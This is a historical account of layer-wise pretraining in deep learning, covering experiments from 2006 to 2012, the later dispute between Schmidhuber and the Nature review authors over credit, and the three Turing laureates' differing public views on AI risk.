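The deep network without pretraining now had a training error of 0.59%, while the one with autoencoder pretraining still had 0%. In the slides for their NIPS talk, Bengio and colleagues concluded that it was "really an optimization problem and a representation problem". The result supports them, but optimization alone doesn't explain why supervised pretraining, which also achieved a training error of 0%, had a test error of 1.9%, against 1.6% for the autoencoders. The autoencoders must have led to a solution that worked better on new images.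 Bengio and colleagues acknowledged something like this in the slides' conclusions, where they noted that the unsupervised part "regularizes".

### When the input says little about the target

Unsupervised pretraining can only help if the structure of the inputs is related to what the network has to predict. MNIST is a favourable case, since images of the same digit form fairly distinct clusters. To test a harder case, the Montreal group tried to predict the next month's return on cotton futures from 13 averages of past returns and squared returns, with 3,135 training examples and 1,000 test examples.

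For this task they added partial supervision. At each step, the program updated the first layer's weights once by contrastive divergence and once to reduce the error in predicting the target. Supervising the first layer was enough, because the layers above tended to preserve information about the target. The test error fell from 35.8% to 31.4%, compared with 43.0% for a deep network without pretraining.

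Changing the input units reduced the error more than partial supervision did. The original RBM treats each input as the probability that a unit is on, which suits pixel brightness but not financial returns. Replacing these inputs with Gaussian units, which can take any value, had already reduced the error from 45.0% to 35.8%. The test set is less informative than its size suggests. The 5,135 examples, including those for validation, are presumably daily, since monthly data would cover more than 400 years. The months predicted from neighbouring examples would then mostly overlap, and the test set would cover only about four years. On a second task, predicting the age of abalone shellfish, partial supervision with Gaussian units made almost no difference.

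### Optimization or regularization?

The Montreal group used far more computing time when it returned to the question of why pretraining worked. *The Difficulty of Training Deep Architectures and the Effect of Unsupervised Pre-Training*, by Erhan et al. (2009), credited pretraining with both helping optimization and acting as a regularizer, which restricts how a network can fit its training data so that it does better on new data. In *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2010) then compared the two explanations. Pretraining should lower the training error if it helps optimization, but if it is a regularizer, the training error may well rise while the test error falls.

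They trained networks with one to five hidden layers on MNIST, with and without pretraining, and repeated the main experiments from up to 400 random starting points, whereas earlier studies had used one or a handful. They pretrained with RBMs and denoising autoencoders. A denoising autoencoder has to reconstruct an input from a version in which some values have been randomly set to zero, so copying what it receives no longer works.

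With pretraining, the test error fell steadily from one hidden layer to four. Without it, the error rose after two layers and varied much more between starting points, and five-layer networks failed to train. The best networks without pretraining therefore had two hidden layers and an average error of 1.77%. Pretraining reduced this to 1.37%. The improvement is well outside the variation between runs, but much smaller than the drop from 2.4% to 1.2% in the 2006 paper.

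Erhan and colleagues tested whether pretraining helps simply by giving the weights a better size. They made a histogram of each layer's pretrained weights and drew new starting weights at random from it. The new weights had the same distribution of sizes but no longer worked together as features. With two hidden layers, the average error was 1.69%, barely better than with the usual random start. This rules out one alternative way of choosing random weights, though researchers later found better ones.

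Several other results pointed to regularization:

- In networks with two or three hidden layers, pretraining did not reliably lower the training cost. But when networks with and without pretraining had reached the same training cost, the pretrained ones had a lower test cost.
- Pretraining helped networks with large layers and harmed those with small ones. This is typical of a regularizer, because a small network is already restricted. A small layer may also spend its few units on features that describe the image well but don't help to identify the digit.
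- The 20-unit result reversed. Bengio and colleagues had used early stopping, which ends training when the error on held-out data stops improving. Early stopping is itself a regularizer and may have halted the networks without pretraining before they had finished fitting the data. When Erhan and colleagues let training continue, the pretrained networks had the higher training error and still the lower test error.

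The last of these removes the main evidence for the optimization explanation in the 2006 paper. But Erhan and colleagues also found that pretraining differs from an ordinary regularizer, whose benefit should shrink as the training data grow because there is less risk of memorising them. Using an almost unlimited supply of distorted MNIST digits, they trained some networks on 10 million labelled examples and others on 2.5 million unlabelled examples followed by 7.5 million labelled ones. The advantage of pretraining did not disappear. A pretrained network with one hidden layer also made fewer errors on its training examples, as the optimization explanation predicts.

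These experiments used only one random starting point, so they are weaker evidence than the ones on ordinary MNIST. The distinction between the two explanations is also less useful with so much data. When nearly every training example is new, training error and test error measure almost the same thing, and anything that improves one also improves the other.

Erhan and colleagues proposed that early training largely determines which solution a network reaches. As the weights grow, the units become more strongly nonlinear, and gradient descent can no longer move easily between regions of possible solutions. Pretraining would then work by starting the network in a region where solutions generalise well. To test this, they divided the 10 million training examples into successive blocks of one million, replaced each block in turn with ten different random samples, and measured how much the trained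 network's outputs varied. The early examples influenced the outputs more than most later ones did, and pretraining reduced the variation.

For classifying MNIST digits, the evidence favours regularization as the explanation, at least with ordinary amounts of data. The explanation is probably different for the deep autoencoders in *Science*, where pretraining greatly reduced the training error as well. Erhan and colleagues suspected that the narrow code layer made those networks harder to optimize.

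### Sparse codes in New York

LeCun's group used another kind of layer, trained to produce sparse overcomplete codes. Ranzato, Poultney and colleagues described it in *Efficient Learning of Sparse Representations with an Energy-Based Model*, also at NIPS in 2006. A code is overcomplete if it has more units than the effective dimension of the data, and sparse if only a few units are active for any given input. Their MNIST code had 196 units, fewer than the 784 pixels, but they counted it as overcomplete because digit images vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways.

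Using many units makes categories easier to separate, and if only a few are active at once, each can represent a recognisable part, such as a pen stroke. Sparse coding also had a biological motivation. In his 2006 summer school slides, *Efficient Learning of Sparse Overcomplete Representations with an Energy-Based Model*, Ranzato cited an estimate that between 1 in 25 and 1 in 63 neurons in strongly stimulated visual cortex are active at once.

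Sparsity also prevents the network from learning to copy its input. Ranzato, Boureau and colleagues demonstrated the problem in *A Unified Energy-Based Framework for Unsupervised Learning*, using points along a spiral in a plane. An ordinary autoencoder with 20 hidden units learned to reconstruct practically every point in the plane, so it had learned nothing about the spiral. Limiting how much information the code can carry avoids this, and sparsity is one way to do so.

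The 2006 model has an encoder with weights W_C, a decoder with weights W_D, and a code Z between them. The code is not simply the encoder's output. The program can adjust it separately for each input X, so as to minimise the energy

E = ½‖Z − W_C X‖² + ½‖X − W_D Z̄‖²

The first term measures how far the code is from the encoder's prediction, and the second measures the reconstruction error. Z̄ is the code after it has passed through a function that the group called the Sparsifying Logistic. For unit i and training example k, this function is

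z̄ᵢ(k) = η exp(βzᵢ(k)) / ζᵢ(k),  where  ζᵢ(k) = η exp(βzᵢ(k)) + (1 − η) ζᵢ(k − 1)

Here ζ is a running average of the unit's recent activity, η sets how rarely the unit turns on, and β sets how sharply it does so. On MNIST, η was 0.01 and β was 1. With these values, a unit whose input stays constant has an output of 0.01. If its input suddenly rises by 5, the output rises to 0.60. The function is in effect a logistic curve whose threshold follows the unit's usual input, so each unit has a low output for most examples. The moving threshold also prevents a few units from being on all the time while the rest stay off, a problem that earlier methods needed special corrections to avoid. After training, the threshold is fixed.

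For each training example, the program does the following:

1. It passes the input through the encoder to get a first guess at the code.
2. It holds the weights fixed and adjusts the code by gradient descent to lower the total energy.
3. It holds the code fixed and takes one gradient step on the encoder and decoder weights.

The decoder learns to reconstruct inputs from good codes, and the encoder learns to predict those codes. After a few thousand examples, the second step needed only about four iterations. Once trained, the encoder alone approximates the best code well.

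Forcing the code to equal the encoder's output would turn the model into an ordinary autoencoder, which backpropagation could in principle train, but this failed in practice. Most units in a sparse code are off most of the time, on the flat part of the logistic curve, so hardly any of the error signal reaches the encoder. Adjusting the codes directly worked much better. Ranzato and colleagues suspected that this was because there are many more code values to adjust than encoder weights, but they did not test the explanation.

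They then used the method to pretrain the first layer of a convolutional network. They learned 50 features from 5-by-5-pixel patches of MNIST digits and used them as the layer's starting weights. These weights stayed fixed for the first ten passes through the data, and then backpropagation trained the whole network.

| Training images | Random first layer | Pretrained first layer |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1.01% | 0.89% |
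| 60,000 | 0.70% | 0.60% |
| 60,000 plus 550,000 distorted copies | 0.49% | 0.39% |

Pretraining helped by a similar amount in all three cases, so the improvement is less likely to be pure luck. But in each of the last two rows the difference is ten test images, and the paper doesn't report how much results varied between random starts. The 0.39% error was the lowest reported on MNIST at the time. It beat the previous record of 0.40% by one image, which Ranzato and colleagues said was not statistically significant.

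The experiment is also weak evidence about training deep networks. It pretrained only the first layer, whose 50 filters have 1,250 weights in total. The convolutional network already trained well from random weights, with a training error of 0.01% according to the summer-school slides, so pretraining could barely improve the optimization. Making the network larger had helped more than pretraining did. LeCun's earlier, smaller convolutional network had a test error of 0.95%, compared with 0.70% for the larger one trained from random weights.

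The group stacked its layers the following year. Ranzato, Huang and colleagues (2007), in *Unsupervised Learning of Invariant Feature Hierarchies with Applications to Object Recognition*, trained one level of sparse features and then a second level on the outputs of the first. Each level kept only the strongest response of a feature within a small area, so shifting the image slightly had little effect on the output. *Sparse Feature Learning for Deep Belief Networks* (2007) also stacked sparse layers and compared them with RBMs.

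On MNIST the two-level system had an error of 0.64%, no better than the 2006 network. On Caltech-101, a collection of photographs of 101 kinds of object, it classified 54% of the test images correctly after training with only 30 labelled photographs per category. LeCun (2007) reported in a talk that a convolutional network trained only with labels reached just 20% with the same number of examples. The two systems also differed in other ways, so pretraining may not account for the whole gap, but unsupervised learning helped far more when labels were scarce than it did on MNIST.

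## What replaced layer-wise pretraining, and the dispute over credit

Between 2010 and 2012, researchers found other ways to get most of the benefits of pretraining, which made it unnecessary. Four of the five most important papers came from the groups in Toronto and Montreal that had introduced the technique.

### Better optimization and better starting weights

The clearest evidence for pretraining in 2006 came from the curves task, where the deep autoencoder learned almost nothing from random weights. Martens (2010), in *Deep learning via Hessian-free optimization*, trained the same autoencoder from random weights and got a lower error than with pretraining. He argued that gradient descent had slowed almost to a halt, rather than reached a poor solution, in places where the error behaves like a long, narrow valley. Large steps bounce between the walls, and steps small enough to avoid this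 make hardly any progress along the floor.

Martens used a method that takes account of curvature, which is how quickly the slope itself changes. In a direction d, Newton's method moves a distance of

−∇fᵀd / dᵀHd

where ∇f is the gradient of the error f, and H, the Hessian, is the matrix of its second derivatives. If the slope is gentle but the curvature is small too, the step can still be long. Martens gives the example of two units in the same layer with nearly identical weights. The network would benefit from making them different, but the error at first changes very little as they move apart, so gradient descent barely separates them. The curvature in that direction is also close to zero, so Newton's method moves them much further.

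The MNIST autoencoder has about 2.8 million weights, so its Hessian would have about 8 trillion entries. Hessian-free optimization computes only the product Hd, not the matrix itself. This product is approximately [∇f(θ + εd) − ∇f(θ)]/ε, where θ stands for all the weights and ε is a small number, so each product takes about one extra gradient calculation. The conjugate gradient algorithm then uses many of these products to find a good step. Martens also adapted the method to neural networks, for instance by replacing H with an approximation whose curvature is never negative.

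The table gives his test errors. For the first column, he ran Hinton and Salakhutdinov's method for longer than they had, so the errors are lower than the ones they published.

| Task | Pretraining, original fine-tuning | Random start, Hessian-free | Pretraining, Hessian-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curves | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| MNIST | 2.72 | 2.78 | 2.46 |
| MNIST, with a penalty on large weights | 2.61 | 2.55 | 2.28 |

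On MNIST, Martens's Hessian-free method reached almost the same training error with pretraining (1.63) as without it (1.64), so pretraining was no longer needed to aid optimization. It still lowered the test error by acting as a regularizer, the role that Erhan and colleagues had emphasised.

Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, made a much simpler change. They worked out how the size of the starting weights affects signals moving through the network. If the units stay in the nearly straight middle of their S-curve, a layer with n inputs multiplies the signal variance by n × Var(W), where Var(W) is the variance of its weights. The usual method drew each weight uniformly at random from between −1/√n and 1/√n, which makes this factor ⅓, so only 1/243 of the variance is left after five layers. The error signals shrink in the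 same way as they travel back through the network.

Keeping the signals constant in both directions requires Var(W) to be 1/n for the layer's inputs and also 1/n for its outputs, which is impossible if the two numbers differ. Glorot and Bengio compromised on

Var(W) = 2 / (n_in + n_out)

which means drawing the weights from between ±√6/√(n_in + n_out). For two layers of 1,000 units, the range widens from ±0.032 to ±0.055.

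They tested this on networks with five hidden layers of tanh units, whose output follows an S-curve from −1 to 1. On artificial images of one or two geometric shapes, the error fell from 27.15% to 15.60%. On MNIST it fell only from 1.76% to 1.64%, still well above the 1.37% that Erhan and colleagues had reached with pretraining.

Logistic units did much worse, with an error of 82.61% on the shapes. Glorot and Bengio proposed that the top hidden layer's outputs are at first no use to the output layer, so training pushes them towards zero. A logistic unit has almost no gradient when its output is near zero, whereas a tanh unit's gradient is steepest there. In networks with five hidden layers, the top logistic layer never recovered. Logistic units were standard in the 2006 papers, so some of the difficulty that pretraining overcame probably came from the choice of unit.

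### Rectified units, graphics cards and labelled images

*Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* (Glorot, Bordes and Bengio, 2011) replaced the S-curve with the rectifier, f(z) = max(0, z). Its slope is 1 for all positive z, so an active unit passes the error signal through its curve without shrinking it. The idea came partly from the older line of work, where Vinod Nair and Hinton had used rectified units in RBMs the year before. Glorot and colleagues compared rectifier networks with and without pretraining, using denoising autoencoders on three of the four image sets.

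| Data set | Training images | Error with pretraining | Error without |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 50,000 | 1.20% | 1.43% |
| CIFAR-10, small colour photographs | 50,000 | 49.96% | 50.86% |
| NORB, toys on cluttered backgrounds | 233,172 | 16.46% | 16.40% |
| NISTP, distorted characters | 81.9 million | 32.86% | 32.64% |

Pretraining helped a little on the two smaller datasets and not at all on the larger ones, where rectifier networks without pretraining also beat pretrained tanh networks. Glorot and colleagues concluded that pretraining was unnecessary for purely supervised tasks with plenty of labeled data, although it could still help when most of the data was unlabeled.

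Jürgen Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland asked whether deep networks had failed or just hadn't been trained for long enough. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) ran ordinary backpropagation on a graphics card, which made it about 40 times faster. They also applied new deformations to the MNIST images before every pass through the data, so the network rarely trained on the same image twice. Their best network had five hidden layers and 12.1 million weights. It reached a test error of 0.35% after 114.5 hours of training, which would have taken more than six months without the speedup.

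The previous record was the New York group's 0.39%, so the improvement was four fewer errors. More important for the history of pretraining, a network with nine hidden layers of 1,000 units also trained from random weights and reached 0.44%. In Erhan and colleagues' experiments, networks with five hidden layers had failed to train without pretraining. But Cireşan and colleagues did not pretrain any networks for comparison, and their deformations relied on knowing that the inputs were images. They showed that computing power and extra examples could replace pretraining on this task, but they did not show that pretraining would have been useless.

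In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) combined several of these ingredients on a far harder problem. They trained a convolutional network with 60 million weights on 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. They used rectified units, two graphics cards, altered copies of the images, and dropout, a regularizer that switches off random units during training. The correct category was missing from the network's five best guesses for 17.0% of test images. (The abstract on the conference website gives an earlier figure of 18.9%.) In the 2012 ImageNet competition, a set of their networks had an error of 15.3% by the same measure, against 26.2% for the runner-up.

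Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton used no unsupervised pretraining in "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks" (2012), although they expected it to help. The case for pretraining in 2006 had been that labels were scarce and carried little information, and the large labelled ImageNet dataset had weakened that case considerably. Computer vision researchers then quickly adopted supervised convolutional networks.

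### Pretraining in language models

Today's language models also go through a stage called pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next piece of text. Backpropagation adjusts all their layers together from the start, whereas the 2006 methods trained all the layers together only during fine-tuning.

The two methods share the idea of learning from plentiful unlabelled data before training on a particular task. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (2018), which introduced the first GPT model, Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI listed layer-wise methods among the early work on unsupervised pretraining and cited Erhan and colleagues for the finding that it acts as a regularizer. The algorithms are different, since GPT models do not use RBMs or train layers one at a time.

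### The account in Nature and its critic

In their May 2015 Nature review, *Deep learning*, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton wrote that researchers brought together by CIFAR had revived interest in deep feedforward networks around 2006. They said that unsupervised learning "had a catalytic effect" on this revival, but that purely supervised learning had since overshadowed it. Their account of the revival cites Hinton's 2005 conference paper and three of the four 2006 papers, all from their own groups. LeCun and Bengio were CIFAR fellows, and in the review they and Hinton thanked CIFAR for its support, so the three had some interest in telling the story this way.

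Schmidhuber replied in June with *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*. He proposed that the inventor of a method should get credit for inventing it, and that someone who later popularises it should get credit only for popularising it. He also listed earlier work that the review had left out. Some of the examples closest to the 2006 papers anticipate them much more than others.

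The oldest is by Alexey Ivakhnenko, who published a working method for training deep networks with Valentin Lapa in 1965. The method adds one layer at a time, fits each by regression to the desired outputs, and removes units that don't help on separate validation data. By 1971 Ivakhnenko had described a network with eight layers. This is a precedent for both depth and layer-by-layer training, and it contradicts Glorot and Bengio's statement, at the start of their abstract, that deep networks had apparently not been trained successfully before 2006. But because Ivakhnenko's method trains every layer on the correct answers, the most similar method in the 2006 papers is the Montreal group's supervised pretraining, which did worse than the unsupervised versions.

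Dana Ballard's 1987 paper is much closer to the Montreal method. Ballard proposed joining small autoencoders into a hierarchy, and Schmidhuber calls this the original work on unsupervised stacks of autoencoders. The review cited Bengio's version but not Ballard's. Since Ballard had anticipated the central construction, the main contribution of the 2006 paper was its experimental evidence that pretraining helped.

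Schmidhuber's own example is the neural history compressor of the early 1990s, a stack of recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and carry information forward. The lowest network learns without labels to predict its next input, and each higher network learns a compressed version of what happens in the one below. The top network can then learn to classify the sequence from labelled examples. In his survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks*, Schmidhuber (2014) defined depth by the length of the chain of learnable links between causes and effects, so a recurrent network processing a long sequence counts as very deep.

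This system used the same general strategy as the 2006 methods, and Schmidhuber says it solved tasks that nobody had been able to solve before. But it did not use RBMs or autoencoders, and it processed sequences rather than fixed inputs such as images. Schmidhuber claimed only that the later work was "very similar in spirit and justification", which seems fair. He added that his group had largely replaced these compressors in the 1990s with long short-term memory (LSTM), a supervised recurrent network, so the move from unsupervised to supervised training around 2010 repeated an earlier one.

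Sven Behnke's 2003 network is the least direct precedent. Schmidhuber describes it as a deep convolutional hierarchy that learned increasingly abstract features by restoring damaged images. The network resembles the denoising autoencoders that the Montreal group introduced in 2008 more than it resembles the 2006 methods. It still shows that people outside the CIFAR program were training deep networks shortly before the revival.

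Schmidhuber was right that the review's history was too narrow. The review cites the LSTM paper and his group's work on traffic signs, but does not credit him for pretraining. The two sides disagree less about the revival than the tone of the critique suggests. In *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013), Schmidhuber had written that Hinton and Salakhutdinov's paper "helped to arouse interest" in deep networks. By his own rule, the 2006 authors deserve credit for popularising the general idea and for the specific methods and experiments that were new.

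### Replies and prizes

LeCun replied on Google+, and the post *深度学习大神也撕逼?* on the Chinese programming site CSDN reproduces his reply. He declined to answer the objections one by one. Many people had known the chain rule, the calculus behind backpropagation, but he argued that nobody had made it work for training multi-layer networks until the mid-1980s. He compared this to aviation, where several aircraft flew before 1903 but the Wright brothers get most of the credit because theirs was the first that a pilot could fully control. He also defended the review's statement that most of the field had ignored convolutional networks until 2012, citing his own rejected papers.

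The reply doesn't address the precedents for pretraining. LeCun's standard, that credit belongs to whoever makes an idea work, doesn't settle the matter either, since Schmidhuber maintained that his history compressors had worked. Hinton avoided the argument for longer. In 2020, after Schmidhuber criticised another of Hinton's awards, Hinton wrote on Reddit that a public debate would only encourage Schmidhuber, and that he himself had never claimed to have invented backpropagation.

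Bengio, Hinton and LeCun, who wrote the review, shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and in 2024 Hinton shared the Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield. The Nobel committee cited "foundational discoveries and inventions that enable machine learning with artificial neural networks". For Hinton this mainly meant the Boltzmann machine of the 1980s, although the committee's popular account also describes the 2006 pretraining work. Schmidhuber responded that December with a report, *A Nobel Prize for Plagiarism*, in which he argued that Shun-ichi Amari had published Hopfield's kind of network first and repeated his claim that Ivakhnenko had priority in deep learning.

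In his Nobel lecture, given the same month, Hinton compared the RBM to an enzyme, which makes a reaction happen and is then no longer needed. The Nature review had made a similar point about unsupervised learning nine years earlier, and the comparison fits the experiments of 2010 to 2012 well.

LeCun has since faced a similar complaint about newer ideas. In *The False Glorification of Yann LeCun*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accuses him of presenting the case against relying on ever larger language models as his own. Marcus says he made that case first, so he is a party to the dispute.

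### The three men in arguments about AI risk

Journalists and campaigners often call the Turing laureates Hinton, Bengio and LeCun the "godfathers of AI" when citing their views on whether AI could cause a catastrophe. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers, and at the Nobel banquet in 2024 he warned that nobody knows whether humans can stay in control of machines more intelligent than themselves. He and Bengio signed a 2023 statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and in October 2025 both backed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. In 2025 Bengio also founded LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safer AI systems. LeCun signed neither statement. He told The Wall Street Journal in 2024 that the idea that AI could threaten humanity was "complete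 B.S.", and he argues that language models lack common sense and a grasp of the physical world. All three understand the technology well from their work on training neural networks, but that work is much weaker evidence that any of them can predict how far AI will advance or whether people will be able to control it.
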